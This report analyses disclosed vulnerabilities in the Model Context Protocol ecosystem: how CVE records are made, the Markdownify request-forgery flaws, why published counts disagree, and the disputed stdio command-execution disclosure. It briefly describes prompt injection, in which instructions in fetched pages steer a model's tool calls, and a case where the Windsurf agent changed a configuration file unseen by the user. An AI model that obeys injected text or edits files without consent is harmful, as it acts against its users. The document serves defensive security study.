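# Disclosed vulnerabilities in the Model Context Protocol ecosystem: counts, classes, severity, ownership and patch times

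## The Model Context Protocol and how a flaw gets a public record

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that AI applications use to call outside tools such as a database, a folder of files or a web search. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced it in November 2024. Developers mostly build on it with software development kits (SDKs), libraries that handle the protocol's messages. When the current specification came out in July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main SDKs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds download the same library repeatedly, so this is not a count of users, but it gives a rough idea of how much software contains MCP code.

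Some of that code has security flaws, which researchers and maintainers have been publicly recording since 2025. They usually do this through a CVE record, an entry with a unique identifier such as CVE-2025-5276, published under the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program. Published tallies of MCP vulnerabilities draw heavily on these records, so it matters how a record is created and who fills it in.

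### Clients, servers and a tool call

The project's own *Architecture* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes the host as the AI application, such as a chat program or coding assistant. The host creates a separate client for each server it uses, and each client exchanges messages only with its own server. The server is a program that offers tools, and it receives only the information it needs for its task. The host keeps the full conversation and handles permissions and the user's consent.

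The client and server exchange messages in JSON-RPC, a text format for requests and replies. The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification of November 2025 defined two standard transports for these messages. With stdio, the client starts the server as a process on the same machine, writes to its standard input and reads from its standard output. With Streamable HTTP, the server runs as a web service, which can be remote. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, MCP was first designed for one desktop application communicating with one local process over stdio. The July 2026 specification suits remote servers better because each request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities. As the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained before the release, this lets an operator put a server behind an ordinary load balancer and drop the shared session store.

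The transport affects who can reach a flaw. A stdio server normally runs on the user's machine with the user's own permissions. A server on the web is an ordinary web API, as the security company PortSwigger points out in *MCP server vulnerabilities*. It accepts requests from any client able to send them, whether or not an AI model is involved.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) divides a tool call into five steps. Its example is Markdownify, an open-source server that converts web pages and other files into Markdown, a simple text format.

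1. The server gives the client a name, a description and an input schema for each tool, and the client passes these to the model. For the web page tool the description is just "Convert a webpage to markdown", and the input is a URL.
2. The user asks for something, for instance a news page in Markdown.
3. The model reads the request alongside the tool descriptions, chooses the tool and fills in the URL.
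4. The client sends the call to the server. The server's code fetches the page and converts it, and the client hands the text back to the model.
5. The model reads the result, then answers the user or calls another tool.

The model never receives the tool's code, so it cannot determine whether the server checks the URL before fetching it. If that check is missing, the server will fetch an unsafe URL unless the model happens to refuse the request. The returned text also enters the model's context, where hostile instructions in a web page can steer the next call (prompt injection).

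### From discovery to publication

In an orderly disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw reports it privately to the maintainer. The maintainer prepares a fix during an embargo, and the two publish on an agreed date. The maintainer's notice is called an advisory. On GitHub, which hosts much open-source code, this is a GitHub Security Advisory. It has an identifier beginning with GHSA and may also have a CVE identifier.

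These steps do not have to happen in this order. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) describe them as common elements of a disclosure policy, but the programme requires no particular policy. The rules also recommend giving a flaw an identifier whether or not a fix exists, so a published record does not show that a patch is available.

Only a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can assign the identifier. CNAs include software vendors, open-source foundations, security research firms and bug bounty companies, and each may assign identifiers only within a scope approved by the programme. The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier, gets the first opportunity. If it declines a flaw that is already public, or does not respond for 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether a vulnerability exists and, if it does,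 direct another CNA to assign an identifier. After a CNA makes an identifier public, it has 72 hours to publish the record. The record cannot be the first public disclosure, so another public page about the flaw must appear beforehand or at the same time.

After a record is published, the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) copies it and may add a severity score, a classification and a machine-readable product name, though it reduced this service in 2026. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can also add its own section to the record. Operators of dependency scanners, programs that compare the packages in a software project with a list of known flaws, then import the result into their databases. A scanner needs a package name and a version range to make a match, so developers get no warning if the record lacks both.

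### Who fills in which field

These records often use two standards. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a numbered list of weakness types. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on judgements such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether a user has to take part. CVSS versions 3.1 and 4.0 are both in use and can give the same flaw different scores.

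The right-hand column below shows the record for the Markdownify flaw, for which the CNA was the security company Snyk.

| Field | Who supplies it | Can it be empty? | CVE-2025-5276 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | CNA | No | Request forgery in mcp-markdownify-server before 1.0.0 |
| Product and affected versions | CNA; NVD may add a product name | The record has to identify a product, but individual fields can hold "n/a" | Vendor "n/a"; all versions below 1.0.0 |
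| Weakness type | CNA; CISA and NVD may add theirs | A type is compulsory, a CWE number only recommended | CWE-918, from Snyk and from CISA |
| CVSS score | CNA; NVD may add its own | Yes | 7.4 (version 3.1) and 8.2 (version 4.0), both from Snyk |
| Public reference | CNA | No | Snyk's advisory, the fix, the vulnerable line of code |
| Dates of reservation, publication and update | CVE Program's metadata | Not in a published record | 27 May 2025, 29 May 2025, 5 August 2026 |
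| Dates of private report and fix | Nobody has to | Yes | Absent |

A CNA can meet the rules for a record with only an English description, an identifiable product, a type of flaw and one public link. Severity and the fixed version are optional. Anyone who wants to know how long a maintainer took to respond has to check the project's code history and release pages.

### CVE-2025-5276, a page fetcher without an address check

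Before the fix, Markdownify's web page tool checked only that the URL was not empty, then fetched whatever address it received, including pages on the machine where the server ran. This is server-side request forgery (SSRF, CWE-918), in which an attacker gets a server to send requests to places the attacker cannot reach directly. It is also a taint-style vulnerability, meaning that untrusted input reaches a sensitive operation without adequate checks. The attacker does not need access to the server, only a way to get the model to call the tool. The CVE description names three tools that can be exploited this way, for web pages, Bing searches and YouTube.

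Raul Onitza-Klugman, a Snyk researcher, found the flaw. Snyk's advisory, *Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025), appeared on 28 May 2025, one day after the company reserved the identifier. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, reproduces the full record with the origin of each field. The record was published at 05:00 UTC on 29 May. NVD had its copy a quarter of an hour later, and GitHub's advisory came after about an hour and a half, according to the time stamp in OSV's *GHSA-frq9-3hp2-xvxg* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities. CISA added its section that afternoon, noting that a proof of concept existed, that an attacker could not automate the attack, and that the technical impact was partial.

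One company found the flaw, assigned the identifier, wrote the description and set the scores. The rules don't prevent this, and it may be the only way small open-source projects get a record, but it means no second party checked the severity. NVD's *CVE-2025-5276 Detail* (2025) still had no score from NVD in June 2026, and NVD later marked the record "Deferred". Under CVSS 4.0, GitHub's advisory gives the flaw 6.9 and Snyk gives it 8.2, although both start from the same judgements.

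The listed range of affected versions was less stable. Snyk's description at first covered "All versions" of the package. The change log at OpenCVE (2025), a tracking site, shows that Snyk changed this to "before 1.0.0" on 2 July 2026, more than thirteen months after publication. By then other databases listed different ranges. In May 2026 GitLab's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025), the entry for developers who use GitLab's scanner, gave the range as "up to 0.0.1" and offered no solution, while its description still covered every version. OSV's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) defines the range by source code changes instead of package versions. Even OpenCVE's page, which had the corrected description at the top, included a statement that no vendor fix was available.

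A fix existed by 29 May 2025, when GitHub's advisory linked to it, as the copy in GCVE (2025) shows. The maintainer had made the server check that the URL began with http or https and that the host was not a private address. But people who install the finished package do not get a change to the source repository until a new version is published. In December 2025 Snyk's advisory still described the fix as pushed to the main branch "but not yet published". By March 2026 version 1.0.0 was out, and Snyk's *mcp-markdownify-server@1.0.0 vulnerabilities* no longer listed the original flaw.

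The two checks were also too weak. Shi and colleagues cite a user who later commented on the change, calling the validation minimal and pointing out that it had inherited every known bypass of the upstream code it came from, so they prefer the word "mitigation" to "fix". Their paper proposes guarding servers with better tool descriptions instead of code patches, which gives them a stake in the point, but other evidence supports them. On 10 December 2025 a second record appeared, CVE-2025-65512, for a flaw that Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-markdownify-server package, versions* (2025) calls a bypass of the first. Certain hostnames could fool the new address check, and it covered only the first URL, so the server followed redirects without checking where they led.

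This second record shows how little a published entry can contain. The official text from the CVE Program (2025) lists vendor, product and version as "n/a" and names the software only in the description. The rules allow this, because a description may supply what the specific fields lack. A person can identify the software from the description, but a scanner often cannot. According to a mirrored copy of the advisory on GitHub, Dependabot, GitHub's own scanner, sends no alerts for the flaw because the advisory has no package attached. Some of the missing information was added later. *CVE-2025-65512* (2025), a page from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, gives a product name, a score of 7.5 and an affected range that ends at version 0.0.2.

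That range is probably misleading. In March 2026, Snyk listed the bypass against version 1.0.0 and knew of no fixed version. Snyk's *mcp-markdownify-server@1.1.0* still had a high-severity request forgery entry in May. Version 0.0.2 was most likely just the newest one the finders had tested. Someone running 1.0.0 who checked only INCIBE's range would not see that Snyk lists their version as vulnerable.

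Tallies of MCP vulnerabilities cover their number, class, severity, ownership and patch time, most of which are hard to settle for the Markdownify pair. The pair counts as two vulnerabilities, but the rules would also have let the CNA file the bypass under the first identifier. The sources agree that the class is CWE-918. The first flaw's severity is high or medium, depending on whose CVSS 4.0 score is used. Both records list the vendor as "n/a", so a reader has to follow the links to find that the code belongs to a GitHub account called zcaceres. The first flaw was fixed within a day of publication if a change to the source code counts, but only after more than six months if the fix has to be in an installable package. The time from the private report to the fix is unknown because the record does not include the date of the report.

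## How many vulnerabilities there are and why the counts disagree

Published counts of MCP vulnerabilities for 2025 range from zero to 99. Dumbris wrote in *Q1 2026 MCP CVE Roundup*, in April 2026, that MCP had no CVEs in 2024 or 2025 and nine in the first quarter of 2026. Noqta's *MCP Security* gives roughly 15 for 2025. Arve Kjoelen, a former chief information security officer of McAfee, counted 99, according to *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*, a page by the company that makes Helmet, an MCP security product.

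Dumbris is wrong, since the first Markdownify record appeared in May 2025. Choosing between the counts of 15 and 99 is harder, because neither was published with a list or a search method.

Two research papers explain how they counted. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, searched the CVE database and kept 24 of 119 records. Shi and colleagues kept 35 of 116 NVD entries and added 18 flaws they found in GitHub issues, for a total of 53. Blogs and news sites mostly repeat two other figures. *MCP Security 2026* (2026) gives "30 CVEs in 60 days", and Pico (2026), in *MCP Security Vulnerabilities in 2026*, gives more than 40 in four months. *modelcontextprotocol*, a page on a CVE aggregator, covers only the MCP project's own code and lists 19.

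| Source | Count | Period | Search method | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kjoelen, in *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis* | 99 | 2025 | Not given | "MCP-related" CVEs |
| Noqta | About 15 | 2025 | Not given | CVEs, no list |
| Dumbris | 0, then 9 | 2024–25, then January to March 2026 | NVD, GitHub and vendor pages; no query given | "Confirmed" MCP-related CVEs, listed |
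| He and colleagues | 24, from 119 | January 2025 to February 2026 | CVE database, "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" | CVEs in servers, clients, SDKs and platforms with MCP built in |
| Shi and colleagues | 53: 35 from 116, plus 18 | To February 2026 | NVD, "MCP"; issues in 100 GitHub projects | Flaws in open-source servers, with or without a CVE |
| *MCP Security 2026* | "30+" | January and February 2026 | Credits NVD and GitHub; no query given | CVEs in servers, clients and infrastructure, no list |
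| Pico | More than 40 | January to April 2026 | Not given | CVEs in any implementation, no full list |
| *modelcontextprotocol* | 19 | To April 2026 | Vendor name | CVEs in the project's own code |

### "30 CVEs in 60 days" and "more than 40"

Neither of these figures can be traced to a published list. *MCP Security 2026*, from early March, cites NVD and GitHub's advisories as the sources for its 30-plus CVEs, but its account of January and February gives no CVE numbers. It divides the total into classes with shares of 43, 20, 13, 10 and 14%. Those shares fit exactly 30 records split into 13, 6, 4, 3 and 4, if the author rounded the last share up to make the total 100, so somebody probably had a list and did not publish it. The article's own timeline dates the worst flaw in its opening summary of the 60 days, a 9.6 in the mcp-remote package, to July 2025.

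Other versions of the claim differ in small ways that suggest copying. AI Agent Digest's *30 CVEs in 60 Days* gives the same total and 43% figure, but puts path traversal (a file path that leads outside the permitted folder) at 13% instead of 10%. *MCP Security 2026* gives 13% as the share for authentication bypass. Noqta reports 30 CVEs "since January 2026" but, a few lines later, reports 30 in a quarter. It also gives 43% as the share of servers open to command injection, while the other two give it as a share of CVEs.

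Other sources name a total of 20 records for these months, fewer than 30. He and colleagues list seven with 2026 numbers. The aggregator page *r-huijts* adds CVE-2026-2178, in a server for Apple's Xcode programming environment, published on 8 February. *model_context_protocol_servers*, an index of flaws in the MCP project's reference servers, adds CVE-2026-27735, dated 26 February. Three flaws in mcp-server-git, the reference server for the version control system Git, have 2025 numbers, but Endor Labs' *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* says they were publicized on 20 January 2026. Dumbris names eight others for the whole quarter, without dates. Thirty is still possible, because each of these lists is incomplete, but nobody outside can check it.

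Pico's "more than 40" most likely comes from adding its "30+" CVEs for January and February to the ten from the security company OX Security in April, though Pico does not show the addition. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* confirms the ten. At least one of them, CVE-2025-65720, has a 2025 number. Pico also leaves the class shares unchanged at 43, 20, 13, 10 and 14% for all the 2026 filings, although the ten new ones all concern command injection. Including them would have raised command injection from 13 out of 30 to 23 out of 40, or about 58%.

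After April, sources kept giving a figure of roughly 40 CVEs but applied it to different sets of software. Hayes's *MCP Ships 40+ CVEs Into a Protocol About to Lock Them In* reports more than 40 since MCP's launch in the four official SDKs alone, whereas Pico had counted all implementations over four months. Hayes's figure, given in July, looks like a misreading, because the project's own code had 19 CVEs listed in April. In early August, Forkast's *The Structural Cost of the MCP Security Crisis* again gave "over 40", this time for implementations in general. Meanwhile, the number of recorded CVEs grew. Kodem's *MCP vulnerabilities* lists three further 2026 CVEs in the official Python SDK, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists more.

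Articles of this kind also mix CVE counts with scan results. Endor Labs examined 2,614 MCP implementations and found that 82% use file operations prone to path traversal. That figure counts programs that call a risky function, but the call is harmless if the program checks the path first. Pico reported the figure as 82% of implementations being vulnerable. *MCP Security 2026* made a similar change in its text and credited the figure to an academic survey.

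### From 119 records to 24

He and colleagues searched for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and found 119 records disclosed between January 2025 and February 2026. Many were about something else because the abbreviation is ambiguous, so the researchers narrowed the set in four steps.

1. **119 to 108.** They removed duplicates and entries that the CVE database marks as reserved or rejected.
2. **108 to 36.** They kept a record only if its description explicitly mentioned MCP in connection with AI. This removed 72 records. The paper gives semiconductor packaging, Linux kernel drivers, industrial control systems and healthcare as other fields where the abbreviation occurs.
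3. **36 to 28.** They required a specific MCP component, such as a server, a client, an SDK or a platform with MCP built in. Eight records mentioned MCP only in passing.
4. **28 to 24.** They dropped four records with incomplete information or unconfirmed status.

Of the 24, the authors class 11 as server flaws, eight as client flaws and five as SDK flaws.

The second step accounts for most of the removals and should be easy, since a description of a chip package rarely looks like a description of an AI tool. The last two steps need judgement, and the paper does not identify the 12 records they removed. The fourth step, which drops thin records, is particularly risky for MCP. It will tend to exclude flaws in small open-source projects, which often get thin records, as Markdownify did for its second flaw.

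### CVE-2025-68205, an audio driver

One of the 11 server flaws has nothing to do with the Model Context Protocol. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-68205* (2025), describes a bug in the Linux kernel's support for HDMI audio. When developers split up the driver code, a copy-and-paste error swapped two functions in a driver called nvhdmi-mcp, which then tried to use a part of the audio system it had not yet set up. The compiler raised no error because the two functions have the same form. The Linux project assigned the identifier and published the record on 16 December 2025, with "Linux" as both vendor and product.

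The audio driver record is a false match that the second step was meant to remove. Its description does not mention AI, and there is no MCP component, so it should have failed the third step as well. The paper lists its type as "Other", and it is the only one of the 24 records with none of the paper's three root causes, which also suggests that something was wrong. Neither NVD's *CVE-2025-68205 Detail* (2025) nor the official record gives it a severity score, yet the paper counts all 24 records in its severity distribution. Without the audio driver, the dataset has 23 records, ten of them server flaws.

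He et al. checked their filter by having two independent researchers review a sample of 30 excluded records. This check could find genuine MCP flaws that the filter had wrongly removed, but not irrelevant records that it had kept, such as the kernel bug among the remaining 24. Reviewing all 24 would have taken less work than reviewing the 30.

The result of the check is also confusing. According to the paper, both researchers found all 30 sampled exclusions appropriate, with 96.7% agreement. But if both had approved all 30, the agreement would have been 100%. A figure of 96.7% means they agreed on 29, so they must have differed on one record, at least at first. The paper does not identify that record or explain how they settled it. Agreement is also a weak test, since two people can apply the same unclear rule in the same way and both be wrong.

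A sample of 30 is also too small to support much confidence. Filtering cut the records from 108 to 24, removing 84. If six of those were genuine MCP flaws, a random sample of 30 would still miss all six about 6% of the time. The sample would also consist mostly of easy cases, because 72 of the 84 were removed at the second step. It would contain only about four of the 12 records whose removal took judgement.

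### The records that are missing

The paper's abstract claims that the filter retained all known high-severity MCP cases from public advisories, but two of the best-known, CVE-2025-49596 and CVE-2025-6514, are missing. CVE-2025-49596 is a flaw in MCP Inspector, the project's debugging tool, that let a malicious website run code on a developer's machine. *mcp-security-workshop* (2026), a catalogue of MCP exploits compiled at the end of March 2026, gives it a severity of 9.4. CVE-2025-6514, which has the 9.6 severity mentioned above, is a command injection flaw in mcp-remote, a tool that connects clients to remote servers. He and colleagues knew of both flaws, since they discuss the first in their review of earlier work and cite a report with the second in its title.

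At least eight other records with 2025 numbers are missing although they concern software with "MCP" in its name:

- the two Markdownify records, CVE-2025-5276 and CVE-2025-65512
- CVE-2025-64443 in MCP Gateway, CVE-2025-59163 in the Vet MCP server and CVE-2025-66416 in the official Python SDK, all in *mcp-security-workshop*
- CVE-2025-53365 and CVE-2025-53366, also in the Python SDK, which Kodem lists
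- CVE-2025-56404 in MariaDB MCP, a database server with a high severity rating in vuln.today's *Model Context Protocol*

Most of the ten missing records were probably left out because the search results were sorted as text and cut short. The paper lists its 24 records in descending order but sorts the identifiers as text, so CVE-2025-9654 comes before CVE-2025-69256. The last entry is CVE-2025-66414. Nine of the missing records, including CVE-2025-6514 and CVE-2025-49596, would come after it in this order, and only CVE-2025-66416 would come before it. A filter based on the records' content would be unlikely to produce such a clean break.

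This is only an inference, because the paper does not describe such a cut. If it is correct, the initial 119 were not the complete search result, and most of the missing records never reached the filter. Reviewing the excluded records could not have revealed that either.

The absence of CVE-2025-66416, which affects the Python SDK, needs another explanation, since the authors kept its TypeScript SDK counterpart, CVE-2025-66414. The two February records, CVE-2026-2178 and CVE-2026-27735, are also absent, although they fall within the stated period.

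### Two peaks in January

The paper's chart of disclosures by month has 14 records in January 2025, one in September, two in December and seven in January 2026. The January counts may be too high because, according to the paper, many records had only a year, which its software turned into 1 January. Fourteen flaws in January 2025 would be remarkable, since the protocol was then two months old.

The paper then describes the seven records of January 2026 as the next clear burst "beyond that normalization artifact", but they are almost entirely the same artefact. By the paper's count, 20 of the 24 records give only a year, which leaves four with an exact date. The three records in September and December must be among those four, so only one of the 21 records in the two Januaries has an exact date. At least six of the seven in January 2026 are therefore there because the software placed year-only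 records in January. The seven are the records whose identifiers begin with CVE-2026. Some may really belong to that month, and the paper's bibliography does date CVE-2026-0621 to January 2026, but the chart cannot establish this for the rest.

The exact dates were available in the records' metadata, and the one for the audio driver is precise to the thousandth of a second. The paper rightly warns readers to be cautious about monthly conclusions, but it later cites this analysis as showing that disclosure rates are accelerating. They may well be, but these dates are not evidence of it.

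### The 53-vulnerability study

Shi et al. also searched in February 2026. The keyword "MCP" returned 116 entries from NVD, and two of them selected 35 that directly concerned open-source MCP servers. He et al. started with 119 records, accepted clients and SDKs as well as servers, and ended with ten genuine server flaws. A broader rule applied to the same records should not yield fewer results, so the two starting pools were probably quite different despite their similar size. The main example in Shi et al.'s paper is CVE-2025-5276, one of the records missing from the 24.

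Their second source was GitHub, where they searched for MCP projects, ranked them by stars from users, and screened them by hand until they had 100 servers. They left out client programs, development frameworks, projects with MCP as a side feature and servers that generate their tool definitions while running. They searched those 100 projects for advisories and issues containing "security", "vulnerability" or similar words. They found 25 advisories, which overlapped with the NVD records, and 147 issues, the public threads in which users report problems. Reading the issues by hand gave them 18 more valid vulnerabilities. The full set of 53 covers 45 servers.

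About a third of the set comes from discussion threads that a search of CVE records would not have found. The true share of such flaws could be higher, because the authors read issues for only 100 popular projects and would have missed threads where people called the problem a bug or a crash without using any of the search words. On the other hand, only the authors judged these 18 to be vulnerabilities, whereas a CVE record requires a CNA to make that decision.

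### What a keyword search misses

A search for "MCP" in CVE descriptions finds a flaw only if someone requested an identifier for it and used the word in the description. Often no one requests an identifier. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes a critical flaw in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, that lets an attacker run commands through a malicious MCP server entry. LangFlow is not among the products in the ten CVEs that Pico lists. Many of the attacks in *mcp-security-workshop* also have no CVE, especially those that use prompt injection. The catalogue includes anything with a documented exploit, an assigned CVE or a working demonstration, so its number of entries is not a count of CVEs.

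The second condition is a problem for products where MCP is one feature among many. A record for a coding assistant can describe a flaw in how the program starts other programs without mentioning the protocol. Someone who knows the product has to decide whether the record belongs in an MCP count.

Searching by product name avoids the ambiguous abbreviation but depends on how databases fill in that field. *model_context_protocol_servers* counts eight CVEs for the reference servers. cvelogic's *lfprojects model_context_protocol_servers CVE Vulnerabilities (0)* covers the same product but lists none, because it shows only exact matches for a machine-readable product name and version. Casual searches also produce low counts. In spring 2026, mcp.directory's *MCP Security 2026* reported "at least seven" CVEs against named MCP servers in NVD, although Shi and colleagues had already found 35.

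Counts of disclosed vulnerabilities leave out flaws that nobody has reported, and there seem to be many more of those. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI to look for vulnerabilities in more than 19,000 open-source server repositories for the security company Trend Micro. Only 4.1% of what the AI flagged was exploitable. Forkast reports an estimate of 600 to 1,650 exploitable servers from a scan of 19,000, apparently the same one. That range is extrapolated from a sample, but even its lower end is more than ten times the 45 servers in the 53-vulnerability study.

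### Which number fits which definition

| What is counted | Defensible count |
|---|---|
| CVEs in the MCP project's own code, to April 2026 | 19 to 27 |
| CVEs in open-source MCP servers, to February 2026 | At least 35 |
| Known flaws in open-source MCP servers, with or without a CVE, to February 2026 | At least 53 |
| CVEs in any MCP server, client, SDK or developer tool, to February 2026 | About 50 to 130 |

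The first range is 19 to 27. The aggregator's count of 19 may already include the eight CVEs for the reference servers, since different databases file the same code under different vendor names. If it includes none of them, the total is 27, but 19 is more likely.

The lower estimate for all MCP components combines the two papers. Adding Shi and colleagues' 35 server records to the 13 client and SDK records in the 24-record dataset gives 48. Six flaws in neither group bring the total to 54: one each in MCP Inspector and mcp-remote, three in the Python SDK, and the Cursor code editor flaw CVE-2025-54136, which *MCP Security 2026* describes. The two teams may have distinguished servers from SDKs differently, in which case a few records are counted twice, so "about 50" is safer.

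The upper end is much less certain. It adds Kjoelen's 99 for 2025 to the 30 or so that the blogs claim for the following two months. The 99 is probably not a raw keyword result, although it is close to the 116 and 119 that the two papers started with. About 60% of Kjoelen's records are command injection flaws, according to *MCP Security Through the Lens of CVE Data and Breach Analysis*. That share would be unlikely in a set where two thirds of the records came from chip packaging and kernel drivers. Kjoelen may have filtered a larger search result than either paper had. Without a list of the 99 records, the number is plausible but unconfirmed.

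Noqta's count of 15 for 2025 is too low on any broad definition. The 24-record dataset has 16 genuine MCP records with 2025 numbers. Adding the ten missing from that dataset and the Cursor flaw brings the total to 27, which includes only vulnerabilities named in a handful of incomplete lists.

None of these ranges extends to the present. He and colleagues maintain a newer version of their dataset on the sharing platform Hugging Face and say it goes beyond the original 24, but the paper does not give its size. Later counts, such as Forkast's "over 40" in August 2026, have no published method. The new SDK records alone make the total higher than it was in February.

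## What counts as one vulnerability

The counts above treat each CVE record as one vulnerability. The number of records a discovery produces depends on the CNA that handles it and the rules that CNA must follow. In April 2026, OX Security and Anthropic disagreed about how the official SDKs start stdio servers. Depending on who is right, this counts as no vulnerability, one, or more than ten.

The latest version of the CVE Program's rules for CNAs, 4.2.0, took effect on August 25, 2026. The rules use MUST for obligations, SHOULD for recommendations and MAY for optional actions.

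### Whether a flaw counts, and how many times

The programme defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, even an implicit one.

If a supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability, CNAs should agree (rule 4.1.1). There is no matching rule for a supplier who decides that its product has none. Behaviour with no security impact should not count as a vulnerability (4.1.2). Insecure default settings should count (4.1.3), but a well-documented change that an authorised user makes to the defaults should not (4.1.3.5). A CNA must not base its decision solely on whether a product uses AI or runs in the cloud (4.2.3). If a CNA can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign an identifier (4.4.3).

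Other rules determine the number of identifiers:

| Situation | Rule | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Two flaws, each fixable without the other | 4.2.11 | Should be two |
| Two flaws, and the CNA is unsure whether each is fixable alone | 4.2.12 | Should be one |
| Two flaws that depend fully on each other | 4.2.15 | Must be one |
| A weakness that an incomplete fix left behind | 4.2.8 | A new one or the old one |
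| Several products with the same vulnerable code | 4.2.13(1) | Must be one, which they share |
| Several products with the same flaw in separate code, or the CNA is unsure | 4.2.13(2) and (3) | Should be one per product |
| Several products that use another product's functionality or specification, which has a secure way of use | 4.2.14(1) | Must be one per vulnerable implementation |
| The same, with no secure way of use | 4.2.14(2) | Must be one |
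| The same, and the CNA is unsure | 4.2.14(3) | Should be one per vulnerable implementation |

A CNA that is unsure whether to count two flaws separately should merge them if they are in the same product and keep them separate if they are in different products. The same mistake repeated across many small projects will therefore add more to a tally than several related mistakes in one large project. A vulnerability in the Python SDK, however, counts once no matter how many servers contain the SDK, and updating a server to the fixed version does not count as a new vulnerability (4.1.11).

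### Who decides, and how to dispute a record

A Root can overrule a CNA's refusal once the flaw is public. Before then, the requester's options depend on why the CNA refused (4.2.1.3). If the CNA sees no vulnerability, the requester has to open a dispute. If it agrees there is one but does not want to assign an identifier, the requester can ask a CNA of last resort, which covers products outside other CNAs' scopes. One of these, the non-profit MITRE, accepts a request from the finder if the supplier is unwilling or unreachable and MITRE judges the claim valid and new.

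Anyone can dispute a published record or a decision not to assign one (4.6.1). Under a CVE Program (2022) policy, the objector sends written reasons to the CNA, which has three business days to acknowledge them and normally another five to decide. The objector can appeal to the Root, then to the top-level Root, and then to the Council of Roots, which chooses which cases to hear and whose decisions are final.

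One of the policy's examples resembles the stdio case. A researcher claims a vulnerability, the maintainer replies that the software is "behaving as intended", and neither can prove their claim. The record can then stay public with a "disputed" tag and an explanation, which rule 4.5.3.10 requires. The tag may be temporary or indefinite, according to the CVE Program's podcast episode *CVE Records States and Tags*.

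Few disputes seem to get a record rejected. *All American CVE Rejects*, a count of 2023 records by the security company runZero, found 126 of 31,103 with the disputed tag and 17 that had been disputed and then rejected. A tally of published records includes the disputed ones unless its author checks for the tag.

### The stdio disclosure

To connect to a stdio server, a developer gives the SDK the name of a program and its arguments, and the SDK starts that program. If the program isn't an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but only after the program has run. An application that lets other people fill in the program's name therefore lets them run any command on its machine.

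OX Security's researchers noticed this in GPT Researcher, an AI research tool that let users enter their own server command. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that they first suspected an adapter from LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents, and then traced the behaviour to the official SDKs. LangChain and Anthropic both said the behaviour was expected. OX Security published its findings on 15 April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads*.

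By then the company had been through more than 30 disclosure processes and had run commands on six live platforms. Its advisory lists 17 affected products, 12 of them with a CVE identifier:

| How an attacker supplies the command | With an identifier | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Through the application's server settings | GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623), Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617) | LangFlow, two unnamed products |
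| Through the arguments of a permitted command | Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625), Flowise (CVE-2026-40933) | None |
| Through prompt injection that changes a configuration file | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) | None |
| Through a stdio option that the interface does not show | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015) | LettaAI, one unnamed product |

The company's summary of the research has only ten rows and leaves out LangBot and Flowise. It lists CVE-2026-33224 twice, for Bisheng and for Jaaz, so the "10 CVEs" in its heading are nine distinct identifiers. The OX Security advisory gives Jaaz a different CVE number, so the repeat is probably a copying error and ten was the right count.

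The advisory also names 13 projects whose maintainers, including Anthropic, LangChain, Amazon's AWS Labs and NVIDIA, rejected the report. Some replied that their software is meant to let users run code. Others said they only supply the transport layer, or that the code runs in a sandbox where it cannot reach other users' data.

### The two arguments

OX Security's case that the flaw belongs to the SDKs has three premises:

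1. The SDKs run whatever command the configuration names, with no check and no warning to the developer.
2. Many developers who build on the SDKs are not security engineers, so some will pass on commands from untrusted people.
3. One change to the SDKs would protect all of their applications at once.

Anthropic does not dispute the first premise, and the list of affected products is good evidence for the second. Even developers who saw the danger failed to prevent it. Flowise and Upsonic accepted only certain commands, but some of those commands could start any other program if given the right arguments.

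The third premise is the weakest. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* proposes that developers either limit users to a fixed list of commands or set an explicit flag before the SDK accepts arbitrary ones. A fixed list would work for an application that needs only a few known servers. But many of the affected products let users add their own servers, and their developers would probably just set the flag. The flag would still provide a warning that is missing now. But even if changing the SDKs would help everyone, that would not show that the vulnerability is in the SDKs.

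Anthropic's position is known mainly from statements that OX Security passed on. Its premises are roughly these:

1. The stdio transport exists to start a local program, so the SDK has to run the command it receives.
2. The user gets to approve or deny the change to the configuration file.
3. A developer whose application accepts commands from other people is responsible for checking them.

The first premise is sound, and OX Security's own example of intended use is a call in which the developer has fixed the program and its arguments. The second premise holds for someone who edits a desktop program's settings on their own computer, but not for LangFlow, where anyone who could reach the application could get a session token without logging in. The researchers found more than 915 LangFlow instances open to the internet. The second premise also fails for Windsurf, a code editor whose AI agent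 changed the file without first showing the user the change.

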